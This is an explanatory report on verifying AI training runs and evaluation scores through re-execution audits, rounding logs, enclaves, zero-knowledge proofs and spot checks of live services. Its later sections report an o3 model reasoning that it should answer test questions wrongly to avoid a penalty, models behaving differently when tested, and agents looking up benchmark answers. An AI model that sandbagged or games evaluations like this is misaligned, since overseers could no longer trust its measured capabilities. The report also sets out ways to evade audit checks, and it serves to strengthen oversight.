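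Retesting removes errors that occur during the audit, but not errors in the original run. Chips occasionally return a wrong answer without reporting a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the rate at about one event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a run of ten million chip-hours would have 100 to 1,000 events. If the run is divided into a million intervals, up to 0.1% of them could fail every retest. If it is divided into only 10,000 longer intervals, the share rises to between 1% and 10%, and 300 checks would almost certainly include at least one affected interval.

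A bad interval is hard for the auditor to interpret, because a cheat may need only one and an honest developer may have hundreds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a sophisticated cheat could disguise its changes as chip faults, and they list a statistical test for telling the two apart as an open problem. Until such a test exists, an isolated failure, like a gap in the compute ledger, should only start an inquiry.

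### Why identical training gives different numbers

Computers store the numbers in a model with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at each step. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

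A GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training, splits a long sum among thousands of small calculations running side by side. GPU models split the work differently because they vary in their number of processing units and amount of fast memory. Delays in fetching data can also change the order in which the parts are added. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step starts from the output of the last. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, random seed and settings for repeatable results. Repeating a run on the same type of GPU produced an identical model, but repeating it on another type produced a different one.

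An auditor who uses the same type of GPU as the developer can avoid most of the small differences in results, but few outsiders may have one, and the type will go out of production. Accepting small differences lets more people audit, but it also lets a cheat make changes of the same size without being detected. The developer can also write training code that gives identical results on every machine, though it will run somewhat more slowly.

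*OPEN-1B* (2026) shows how much exact reproducibility can slow training. It describes a small language model whose training anyone can reproduce bit for bit, step by step, on ordinary CPUs or consumer GPUs. The project published the data, the code, a saved state every 100 steps and a hash for every step. However, the matrix multiplications at the core of training ran several times slower than in standard software. Partly for that reason, the model was trained on roughly a tenth of the four trillion tokens used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and it did worse on benchmarks. A commercial developer is unlikely to accept that slowdown or to publish its data.

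### Rounding logs and the first point of disagreement

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to make different GPUs produce the same results that takes less computation. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each layer of the network. The differences between GPUs begin in the last digits, so rounding removes nearly all of them.

Rounding can fail to make the two parties' results match when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. Suppose both round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 while the auditor's gives 2.5001. The trainer gets 2 and the auditor gets 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. Values far from a boundary are marked in the log to be rounded as usual, because copying the trainer's direction there could create a mismatch. If the trainer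 rounded 2.0001 down to 2, an auditor who had 1.9999 and also rounded down would get 1.

They tested this on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. For every pairing of the three GPU types, the trainer and auditor ended with identical models. The auditor corrected only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer cannot predict which ones, so it logs far more than the auditor uses. For GPT-2, the log took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the full model. In the unoptimised prototype, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

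Exact agreement also lets the trainer and auditor locate a dispute with very little work. Each hashes the model at each saved state and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the roots match, the models match at every saved state. If the roots differ, the two parties compare the hashes one level down, follow the earliest branch that differs, and repeat. With 1,024 saved states, they need ten rounds to find two neighbouring states where they agree on the first but not the second.

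A judge then repeats only that one interval to find out who is right, and can penalise the trainer for false training or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer that refuses to supply a hash in time fails the audit. For a frontier model, repeating even one interval would take a large cluster of chips, so a court would have to appoint someone to do it.

A dishonest trainer that knows which GPU the auditor will use can try to exploit the rounding log. It can work out which values the auditor will round according to the log, try different combinations of rounding directions, and keep the model it likes best. With n such values, there are 2ⁿ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a back door of its choice this way, because every candidate still comes from the declared data and settings, and the candidates differ less from each other than models trained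 on the same data in a different order. They leave a full analysis to later work.

### One honest auditor or an honest majority

In refereed delegation, several parties claim to know the result of a long computation, and a judge with little computing power settles their disagreements by examining the first step on which they differ. The judge reaches the right answer as long as at least one party is honest. If four out of five auditors colluded with the developer to approve a falsely declared run, the fifth could still prove them wrong.

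An honest developer has similar protection. Even if all five auditors falsely claim a mismatch, the judge will repeat the disputed interval and find that the developer's record is right. This protection requires the judge to be honest and able to reproduce the interval exactly.

The honest auditor must repeat the whole run, which could mean spending another $100 million to check a run that cost $100 million. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that competing training companies could audit each other, since they already have the hardware. An auditor that repeats only a sample can use the same procedure to prove what it finds, but one honest auditor then guarantees detection only when the sample includes a false interval.

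*OVIG* instead has every member of a committee repeat the sampled intervals, and the provider passes only if most of them vote to accept. In a committee of five, three colluding members can clear a dishonest provider or condemn an honest one. The two honest members have nobody to appeal to, even if their numbers are right. A regulator that adopted the scheme could add a judge to repeat disputed intervals, which should be feasible because the permitted difference is public before training starts.

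### Three systems tested in 2026

Tests of three systems published in 2026 measured the overhead of re-running sampled parts of a training run and what the re-runs caught. All three systems concern fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which takes far less computation than the original training.

AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, lets a customer audit a cloud company without seeing its model. The company records the state of the computation at the boundaries of blocks, each covering a few training steps and a few of the model's layers. A secure processor on the company's premises repeats the blocks that the customer selects and returns only the verdict. Each block is small enough to fit in the processor's memory, which is often too small for a whole model. For a language model with 14 billion parameters, recording lengthened training by 11–28%, with larger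 blocks adding less time, and checking a block took between 30 seconds and two minutes.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. Even with the largest blocks, which need the least storage, AFTUNE kept 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples, so a million samples would require about 87 terabytes. AFTUNE also accepts small numerical differences between the original run and the repeated part. These differences grow with block length, so the largest blocks require the loosest comparison.

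*OVIG* tries to set that tolerance by experiment. Before the audit, the researchers repeated honest training on ten types of GPU and recorded how far the gradients differed. They tripled the recorded limits to allow a margin. They compared gradients rather than parameters because the rules for updating a model can shrink a change before it reaches the parameters. They looked at the whole spread of differences because an average can hide a large change to a few numbers.

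*OVIG* tested its limits by altering 200 of 1,000 intervals in each of several runs, for example by dropping a tenth of each batch or using a stale gradient. The check rejected every altered interval and no unaltered one. A harder test used a provider that knew the limits and made the largest change that would still pass. In a language model with four billion parameters, that provider could change 86% of the answers it targeted when there were no limits, but it changed none under *OVIG*'s limits. A simpler check in the style of proof-of-learning, which measured only the overall distance between models, accepted all the attacks when the intervals were 2,000 steps long.

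Ordinary benchmarks would have missed this kind of tampering. In a separate experiment on an image model, the attacker changed all ten answers it targeted, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

ReplayAudit, by Xia and colleagues, requires an exact match, so the auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software as the original run. On models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the auditor reproduced all 2,100 steps bit for bit. Keeping the records added less than 1% to the running time, but making the GPU's results repeatable added much more. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the total increase was 13% with short training texts and 50% with texts four times as long.

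| | AFTUNE | *OVIG* | ReplayAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model | 14 billion parameters | 4 billion, mostly with about 25 million of them trained | 14 billion; 7 billion for a complete audit |
| Test for a match | Difference within a chosen tolerance | Gradient differences within measured limits | Exact equality |
| Added cost | 11–28% at 14 billion parameters, before auditing | 14.3%, including checks on 5% of intervals | 13–50% at 7 billion parameters, before auditing |
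| Detection | 65% with 10 checks if 10% of blocks are false (calculated) | Every altered interval that was checked | 5% with 10 checks if 1 step in 200 is false (calculated) |
| False alarms | Depend on the tolerance | Up to 0.43% of honest intervals before the limits were tripled; up to 1.1% afterwards on unfamiliar data | None in 15,000 simulated trials |

*OVIG*'s perfect detection rate applies only to the intervals that the committee checks. Its 14.3% overhead is for a planned run of a million steps, divided into 500 intervals, of which the committee checks 25. A provider with one false interval would go undetected 95% of the time, so *OVIG* requires a deposit that the provider loses if caught. By the deterrence formula for covert security, a 5% chance of detection requires a penalty at least 19 times the gain from cheating. A deposit that large is easy to arrange for the paper's small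 job, where it came to $493, but much harder for a frontier training run.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of checks. The highest false-alarm rate, 1.1%, occurred when the researchers set the limits on one dataset and applied them to another. At that rate, 25 checks would wrongly reject an honest provider about 24% of the time. The deposit calculation assumes a 0.5% chance of wrongful rejection for the whole audit, which would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per check.

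Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, show that checking more often cannot make up for a high false-alarm rate. They study a market in which strangers run AI models for pay and forfeit their unpaid earnings if an audit finds cheating. Let d be the chance that a check catches a false job, f the chance that it condemns an honest one, γ the gain from cheating as a share of the payment, and ε the share of income that an honest worker will tolerate losing to false alarms. An audit rate that deters cheats without driving honest workers away exists only if

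f/d ≤ ε/γ.

More frequent checks increase the expected penalties for cheats and honest workers in the same proportion. If honest workers tolerate losing 1% of their income, cheating saves the full payment, and audits catch 90% of the cheats they examine, then audits can wrongly fail at most 0.9% of the honest work they examine. This result is about running models, but the same conflict arises whenever a failed training check carries an automatic penalty.

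Xia and colleagues tested whether an auditor can find altered training steps with fewer checks by choosing which steps to check. Their system ranks the steps by how unusual their reported losses (a measure of the model's errors) and parameter changes look, and concentrates most of its checks on the top 15%. When the provider had secretly quadrupled the step size at five of 100 steps, the system needed 12 checks for a 90% chance of checking at least one of them, compared with 37 if the steps were chosen uniformly at random. The median audit time fell by 49%. When the provider had instead skipped five updates, none of those steps ranked as unusual, so the system needed 46 checks for the same chance, more than the 37 needed with random selection, and the audit took 38% longer.

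These savings are optimistic, because the researchers chose the number of checks knowing where the false steps were. The provider also writes the reports used for the ranking and could smooth them. Choosing some checks uniformly at random limits what the provider can gain from smoothing.

Even a few checks can take a long time relative to training. In a complete audit of a 100-step training run for a 7-billion-parameter model, the auditor rejected a false report on its eighth check. By then it had repeated 34 steps, because each check starts from the last saved state and sometimes must also repeat the interval before it. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

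### Drawing the sample in public

All the detection rates above assume that the developer cannot predict which parts of the run will be sampled. The sample must therefore be drawn after the developer has made its commitments, or the developer could cheat only in the parts that won't be checked. *Trusting What You Cannot See* also advises delaying checks until training is over where possible, since a provider that sees early checks may learn which parts the auditor rarely samples and move its changes there.

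In AFTUNE, the customer privately draws a random sample of training intervals to check. That is reasonable when the customer is the likely victim, but an auditor paid by the developer could leak the selection in advance or avoid the intervals the developer wants to hide. An outsider would see only the numbers of the selected intervals and could not tell whether they were chosen at random.

Public randomness removes the auditor's discretion. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes an unpredictable number at fixed times, and in some designs several organisations produce each number jointly so that no single one controls it. In the design by Xia and colleagues, the developer first seals its records under one final hash, R. The auditor acknowledges the seal, waits for the beacon's next number, b, and computes a seed:

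seed = H(b ‖ R).

A published rule turns the seed into a list of intervals. Neither party can know the list until b appears, after which anyone can recompute it and check whether the auditor reported on the right intervals.

The rules must also fix which beacon number counts and let the developer seal its records only once. Otherwise, a developer that disliked the sample drawn could change an irrelevant byte in its records, seal them again and get a new sample. If it had one false interval, with a 30% chance of being in each sample, it would need fewer than two attempts on average to get a sample that missed it. Lin and Zhang prevent this by specifying the beacon round in the signed job agreement before the work starts.

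Xia and colleagues used a real beacon in a toy example, but their main prototype generated its randomness locally. A public draw also does not stop the auditor from lying about the results, and the public cannot repeat the checks if the model and data are secret.

### Proving a run without showing it

Re-execution normally requires the developer to hand over saved models and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer could prove, without revealing the parameters or the text, that it knows a saved state matching one commitment and a batch from the committed dataset, and that one training step on them gives a state matching the next commitment. If anyone can check the proof, it is transferable evidence. Researchers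 have used the same technique to prove what a hidden model outputs, including in evaluations.

Producing such proofs is extremely slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a ten-million-parameter model. Their own method took six seconds for the same task. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a frontier run this way would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Existing systems also work in exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the rounded one the GPUs performed.

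Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that neither obstacle is fundamental. In their design, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in each layer at every step, and the trainer publishes these hashes in a chain. The auditor later picks a step, a layer and a random sample of the numbers in that layer. The trainer repeats that step on its own GPUs, and a short proof shows that the chosen numbers match the published hashes and that each follows from its inputs under the GPUs' rounding rules. The researchers estimate that not having to perform the whole training step cuts the proof system's work by a factor of about 100,000.

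If the design worked, it could prove that a training run had stayed below a declared maximum number of operations. The proof for each step would add that step's operations to a running total and show that the total was still below the maximum. A developer that had declared 10²⁵ operations could not produce a valid proof for a step that pushed the total above that number. Exposing an undeclared run would still require compute accounting.

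The checks within a step are also a sample. By default, the proof examines 4,605 entries of each matrix. This will almost certainly find an error that affects at least 1% of the entries, since the chance of missing it is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But a single altered entry in a matrix of a million entries would escape more than 99% of the time, for the same reason that a single false interval does.

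The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The GPUs give exactly repeatable results across the whole cluster.
- The auditor can install network taps between machines, or trust signed records from the network cards. Without them, every hash comes from the trainer, which could have invented the computation.
- The proof system is secure.
- The model is dense, and the run is ordinary pre-training in one data centre.

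The last assumption excludes much current practice. The design does not yet cover models that send each token through only part of the network, reinforcement learning, or training runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the first two are increasingly important to the most capable models. The taps also cannot capture traffic between GPUs inside the same machine.

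The overhead figures are mostly estimates. For a 405-billion-parameter model with a $100 million training budget, the researchers expect the trainer's overhead to be about 2–10%, nearly all of it from making GPU computations repeatable. They base this estimate on tests with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. One common way of splitting a large model across GPUs would lose 64–89% of its communication speed in repeatable mode, and the proposed remedy is custom software that does not exist yet.

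The proofs still take a lot of computation. By the researchers' figures, proving one full step of the 405-billion-parameter model would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours. Three hundred such proofs would take more than two million GPU-hours, compared with about ten million for the training. For a mix of challenges, the researchers put the total at a fraction of a percent of the training budget, which is plausible only if most challenges cover a small part of a step.

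The researchers list thirteen open problems and think a proof of concept could be ready in about 36 months. They consider the riskiest problem to be producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the part of training that computes the gradients. Nobody has produced one for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Their first target is a model with a million parameters, and they say that failure there would force them to redesign the protocol.

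## Showing that an evaluation result came from the stated model and test

A developer that has proved how it trained version 4.1 can still report a misleading test score for it. The developer could test a different model, leave out questions with unfavorable results, or deploy another version after the test. A checker can rely on a score such as "12 of 100 dangerous tasks solved" only if they can link it to seven other things, including the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message.

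| What to fix | What could go wrong otherwise | How to tie it to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (its parameters) | The developer tests a safer or weaker model | Hash of the weights |
| System prompt and tools | The tested model lacks a tool that the product has | Hash of the configuration |
| Test set | Someone removes or replaces questions | Hash of the questions |
| Scoring code | The code counts a dangerous answer as safe | Hash of the code and of any model that grades answers |
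| Number of attempts | The developer repeats the test and reports the best result | A log entry at the start of every run |
| Outputs | Someone edits or shortens the answers | Hash of the full transcript |
| Deployed model | The developer replaces the model after the test | Evidence attached to later replies |

An evaluator's signed list of these hashes would not show that running this model on this test produced this score. A reader would need evidence about the computation itself, which can come from a chip or a mathematical proof.

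### A test inside protected hardware

Some server processors can run a program in an enclave, an area of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change what is inside. The processor can also sign a measurement, a hash of the software that the enclave started with, as a hardware attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used it to design a safety test in which the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions:

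1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the scoring code and the questions.
2. An enclave starts from a public software image and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a measurement of the image together with the public key, and the enclave publishes this first attestation.
3. The developer checks the signature and the measurement, then encrypts its model so that only this enclave can open it. The auditor does the same with the code and questions.
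4. The enclave decrypts both and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops either side's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
5. The enclave hashes the model and the test, and the hardware signs a second attestation that ties these hashes to the score. The enclave publishes both in a transparency log and shuts down.

A reader of the log checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's manufacturer and that the measurement matches the approved image. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* adds a third check, for a fresh random number that the checker supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation. If all three checks pass, the reader knows that the approved program ran a particular test on a particular model. The reader sees only the hash of the test, and must trust the auditor and regulator that its questions are good.

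Although the paper's text describes the attestation as covering the score, the data signed in step 5 of its pseudocode include the two hashes but not the score. With that pseudocode, an operator could publish any score next to a valid attestation, so a working system has to sign the score along with both hashes.

After the test, a second enclave serves the model to users. It downloads the test's attestation, hashes the model that the developer loads, and shuts down if the hashes differ. Each reply comes with an attestation that records the model, prompt, reply and test score. A user who receives a dangerous reply can take its attestation to a regulator as transferable evidence. The model's hash does not cover the product's system prompt or tools, so a regulator would want those in the measurement as well. The attestations cover only traffic that passes through the enclave, so the developer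 can still run a different model on another machine.

### What the enclave costs and whom it trusts

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries) and ToxicChat (attempts to provoke toxic replies).

| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU server | GPU |
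|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| XSum similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| ToxicChat toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline overhead of 21.7 times compares the ordinary CPU server with the GPU. The enclave itself costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. At these rates, a test that generates 10 million tokens would cost $580 and take 63 days on one enclave, compared with $12 and 14 hours on the GPU. Most of the difference is because the enclave has no GPU. Nvidia's H100 can extend an enclave to the GPU, and the researchers expect this to reduce the overhead to about five times. They noted in 2025 that such enclaves could not span several GPUs, which would exclude the largest models.

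Memory was also limited, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter. The protocol lets another enclave attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but the two behave differently. Partly because of the compression, the enclave version scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU than the GPU version. A similar drop on a test of dangerous capabilities would make the full model look safer than it is, so the developer should deploy the version that was tested.

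The design assumes attackers who can intercept network traffic, copy the machine's memory, restore it to an earlier state or watch for side channels, which are traces such as timing that leak secrets. It does not cover an attacker who blocks messages, so an operator could hold back a bad score on its way out of the enclave.

The design also requires everyone to trust the hardware's manufacturer. In the prototype, Amazon both makes the hardware and runs the machines. If Amazon colluded with the developer, it could sign an attestation for a test that never took place. It could also frame an honest developer by signing a bad score, and a judge would see a valid signature in either case. Anyone who extracted a signing key could do the same. Researchers have broken several kinds of enclave through side channels, malicious interrupts and manipulated memory, and a manufacturer can revoke a flawed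 version only after someone discovers the flaw.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. A forger would then have to corrupt every manufacturer to deceive a reader who requires all the attestations. But each enclave would hold a copy of the weights and the questions, so breaking any one enclave would leak both.

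### Proving a score mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the manufacturer. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024), the developer publishes each test question, the model's answer, a hash of the model's weights, and a proof that the model with that hash gives that answer. Anyone can check the proofs and add up the score without seeing the weights. If a user later doubts that the deployed model is the tested one, they can challenge the developer to prove that a particular reply came from a model with the same hash.

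These proofs were very slow to generate. For a language model with only 250,000 parameters, proving one token took 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, though checking the proof took under three seconds. South and colleagues therefore proposed that developers answer users immediately and produce proofs later, or only when challenged.

Proving has become much faster since then. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for 512 tokens and 13 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released FlashProve, and Solberg (2026) described a competing system in *Sable*.

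| System | Largest model tested | Amount proved | Proving time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 1 token | 46 minutes | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion (in this test) | One inference | 6.5 minutes | Yes |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 2.2 minutes | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches | Yes |
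| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 1.5 minutes | No |

The hardware differs between rows, so the times show only the general trend. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives a closer comparison from Anthropic's report, in which an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on the same model as FlashProve.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Sable's overhead is 41 to 50 times, and Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. A test with 1,000 questions of that length would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours, which is affordable for an ordinary question-and-answer test.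 The proofs are too short for tests of AI agents, which can run to millions of tokens. Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve's covers 1,024.

Each Sable proof reveals a little about the computation, so the system is not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. Sable does check more of each reply than FlashProve, with a proof that covers every token, the random choices between tokens, and the rule that decides when the reply ends. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a truncated reply as valid. A developer could use this in a safety test to end an answer just before its dangerous part.

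Both systems prove the computation of an integer version of the model, in which every step has one exact result, to avoid rounding differences between machines. The top next token differed between FlashProve's integer model and the ordinary model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, a 100-token reply would match at every position less than one time in 1,000 if the differences were independent. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position.

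A rule that treated every mismatch as misconduct would therefore wrongly flag nearly every honest provider that served the ordinary version. To avoid this, the rule could require developers to test and deploy the integer version, with some loss of quality. Solberg found that the integer versions of two models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU. A looser check could accept replies from the ordinary version, but it would also accept some small substitutions.

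### Random checks on a live service

Methods that need less computing power check only part of the computation or only some of the replies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the developer commit to all the intermediate values in a computation and then reveal those along a few random paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on the model that zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove. But the checker also sees the weights on the chosen paths and could miss a small change elsewhere.

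Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, check whole replies, chosen at random from a live service. Their method could answer the last question in the table above, whether the deployed model is the one that took the test. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to a reference model, which could be the model in the evaluation log.
2. For every reply, it records the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens, and sends the user a commitment to this record.
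3. An auditor, posing as a customer, sends a question and waits for the reply.
4. The auditor then reveals itself and demands a proof.
5. The provider runs the reference model at high precision on the same reply, and proves how far its token scores differ from the recorded ones.

In step 5, the reference model has to follow the tokens the provider chose. Otherwise, one harmless rounding difference could lead it to generate different text, and the rest of the comparison would be useless.

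Small differences are normal, so the auditor looks for large ones. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, large differences occurred at 0.017% of tokens when the provider was honest, 1.7% when it secretly used less precise arithmetic, and 11% when it substituted an 8-billion-parameter model. The auditor flags a reply if too many of its tokens show a large difference. At this setting, the check flagged 42–99% of replies from substituted models, depending on the model and the questions, but only 1.3–10.3% of replies produced with less precise arithmetic.

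A check on a false reply can fail to detect it, so the sampling formula for training intervals must also include the probability of detection. If the provider cheats on a share α of replies and a check detects a false reply with probability d, the chance that n checks all miss the cheating is (1 − αd)ⁿ. With α = 10% and d = 1%, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once. With the same α and the lowest detection rate for substituted models, d = 42%, 70 checks are enough.

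The method slowed the service by 1% or less. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply, but an auditor would need so few that the extra computation would hardly matter to a large service. The auditor still has to trust Intel, because the prototype's proofs come from an enclave on an Intel processor. When Guo and colleagues describe the method as working without trusted hardware, they mean without GPU enclaves.

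The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. The researchers saw no false alarms in a few thousand honest replies, and estimated a rate below 1 in 100,000 by fitting a curve to the most extreme values. They propose checking 3,000 replies a day and rejecting a provider if more than three are flagged. At the estimated rate, an honest provider would almost never be rejected. But 3,000 honest replies without a false alarm can rule out only rates above about 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, an honest provider would be rejected on about one day in three. A regulator should measure the rate on many more honest replies before penalizing providers that fail.

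The threat model covers a provider that cheats on at least a tenth of its replies to save money. It excludes a provider that switches to a more expensive model, as a developer might if it tested a weak model and deployed a strong one. It also assumes that the provider cannot recognise the auditor's questions. Questions about making pathogens would stand out from ordinary traffic, so the auditor should send ordinary questions and use the commitment to link the service to the safety test. The checks do not work if the auditor tells the provider which account it uses.

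### What an authentic log can hide

The reported score could mislead even if every record from these systems were genuine. Suppose a model solves each of 100 dangerous tasks with probability 30% and passes the safety test if it solves no more than 25. A single run passes about 16% of the time. A developer that makes ten runs has an 83% chance of at least one pass, and it can publish a passing run with a valid attestation without the published record showing that there were nine others.

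The choice of settings can also change a result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which adding a missing tool raised scores by more than 10%. In tests of hacking ability, scores kept rising as agents' token budgets grew by several orders of magnitude. A developer that wants a low score on dangerous tasks can set a small token budget, record it accurately in the log, and let readers assume it was enough.

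A model may score highly because the questions leaked into its training data or because it looked up the answers during the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found solutions to hacking challenges on blogs, and others that opened the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face.

The model may also behave differently when it believes that someone is testing it. In one reported case, OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty. Holding the weights fixed does not prevent this, because the same weights produce both behaviours. The wording of the prompt may matter, so it belongs in the log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) records that the agents in its example of 40 hacking challenges knew they were solving security tasks, but were not explicitly told that it was an evaluation.

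### Registering the plan before the first run

Medical journals have long expected researchers to register clinical trials before they enrol patients, so that unwelcome results cannot quietly disappear. A regulator could apply the same idea to AI tests, using commitments and a witnessed log. Before the first run, the developer or evaluator would log a plan with:

- the hashes of the model, system prompt, tools, questions and scoring code
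- the settings, including the token budget
- the number of runs and the rule for combining them
- the passing score
- the grounds for discarding a run, such as a crash

Each run then gets a numbered log entry when it starts and another when it ends, which records its score and the hash of its transcript. The developer can no longer pick a run after seeing the results. If the plan for the test above calls for ten runs and uses their average, the same model passes about 0.03% of the time instead of 83%.

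If the log shows that a run started but not that it ended, the run might have crashed, or someone might have hidden a failed result. As with other missing records, a fair judge cannot assume that the result was hidden. The plan can address this in advance by requiring that interrupted runs be repeated and that their number be published. Ten interruptions in a row would give the auditor good reason to investigate.

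*Attestable Audits* already provides part of this, because the enclave publishes its first attestation before any score exists. If the operator then blocked a bad score, readers would see an attestation with no score after it. But the first attestation covers only the software image and the encryption key, so readers could not tell whose test was missing. The enclave could fix this by logging the hashes of the model and questions after loading them and before running the test.

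Registering an evaluation plan does not show whether the developer has already run the test privately. A developer that has the questions can try them on its own machines, adjust the settings, and register the plan only once it knows the result. Running 1,000 questions of 4,096 tokens each through a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly half an hour on one chip at the speed and utilisation in the earlier example. Compute accounting would not detect a run that small, since the ledger in that example left 8.8 million chip-hours unexplained.

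The evaluator can stop the developer from rehearsing the exact questions by keeping them secret until they enter the enclave. The developer may still practise on similar questions. It may also register several slightly different models and advertise the one that passes, so the log should group plans by developer and let readers see all of them.

### Why scores need transcripts

A registered, attested score can still be wrong if the test is faulty. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an AI agent can handle an airline's customers while following its rules. They collected logs from 13 models and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's rules. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five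 attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

Some of that rise was to be expected, because the researchers had used low success rates to find suspect tasks. Judging by the figures, models passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so removing that half of the test was bound to nearly double the average. The researchers also checked each question by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same errors, which is stronger evidence of faults than the rise in the average.

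Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but the logs showed that simulated customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the rules, for example by granting a refund it should have refused. A regulator who saw only the scores would have had no reason to treat the models differently.

Transcripts can also reveal that a model looked up answers or, if it wrote down its reasoning, that it considered failing deliberately. In another case, o3 considered doing badly on a test but then answered honestly, so its final answer gave no sign that it had considered failing. Kirgis and colleagues want a log to contain the full instructions, every tool call and its result, and the grader's own input, rubric and decision. Without the instructions, for instance, a reader cannot tell whether an agent that took a shortcut broke the rules of the test.

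People cannot read millions of tokens, so AI models do much of the reading, but these models also make mistakes. The researchers recommend checking a sample of the models' judgments against human ones. They argue that looking for one kind of behaviour in a transcript is easier than doing the task. This is plausible, but it does not cover transcripts altered by the system that writes them.

*Attestable Audits* releases only one combined score, which protects both sides' secrets but would have hidden every fault in τ-Bench Airline. The enclave could also hash the encrypted transcripts and include that hash in the attestation. An auditor could later decrypt the transcripts and confirm that they belong to the published score.

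### Keeping weights and questions secret

Developers have commercial reasons to hide weights, and a stolen model could cause harm. They are also wary of releasing transcripts because a competitor could use the model's answers to train a copy of it, as South and colleagues point out. Transcripts may also contain trade secrets or personal data. Evaluators hide questions so that developers cannot train on them, and some questions are themselves dangerous. In the grant-scoring design, the agency keeps its scoring rubric secret because applicants would otherwise write for the model instead of improving their proposals.

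The methods divide these secrets differently.

| Method | Who can see the weights | Who can see the questions | What a reader must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
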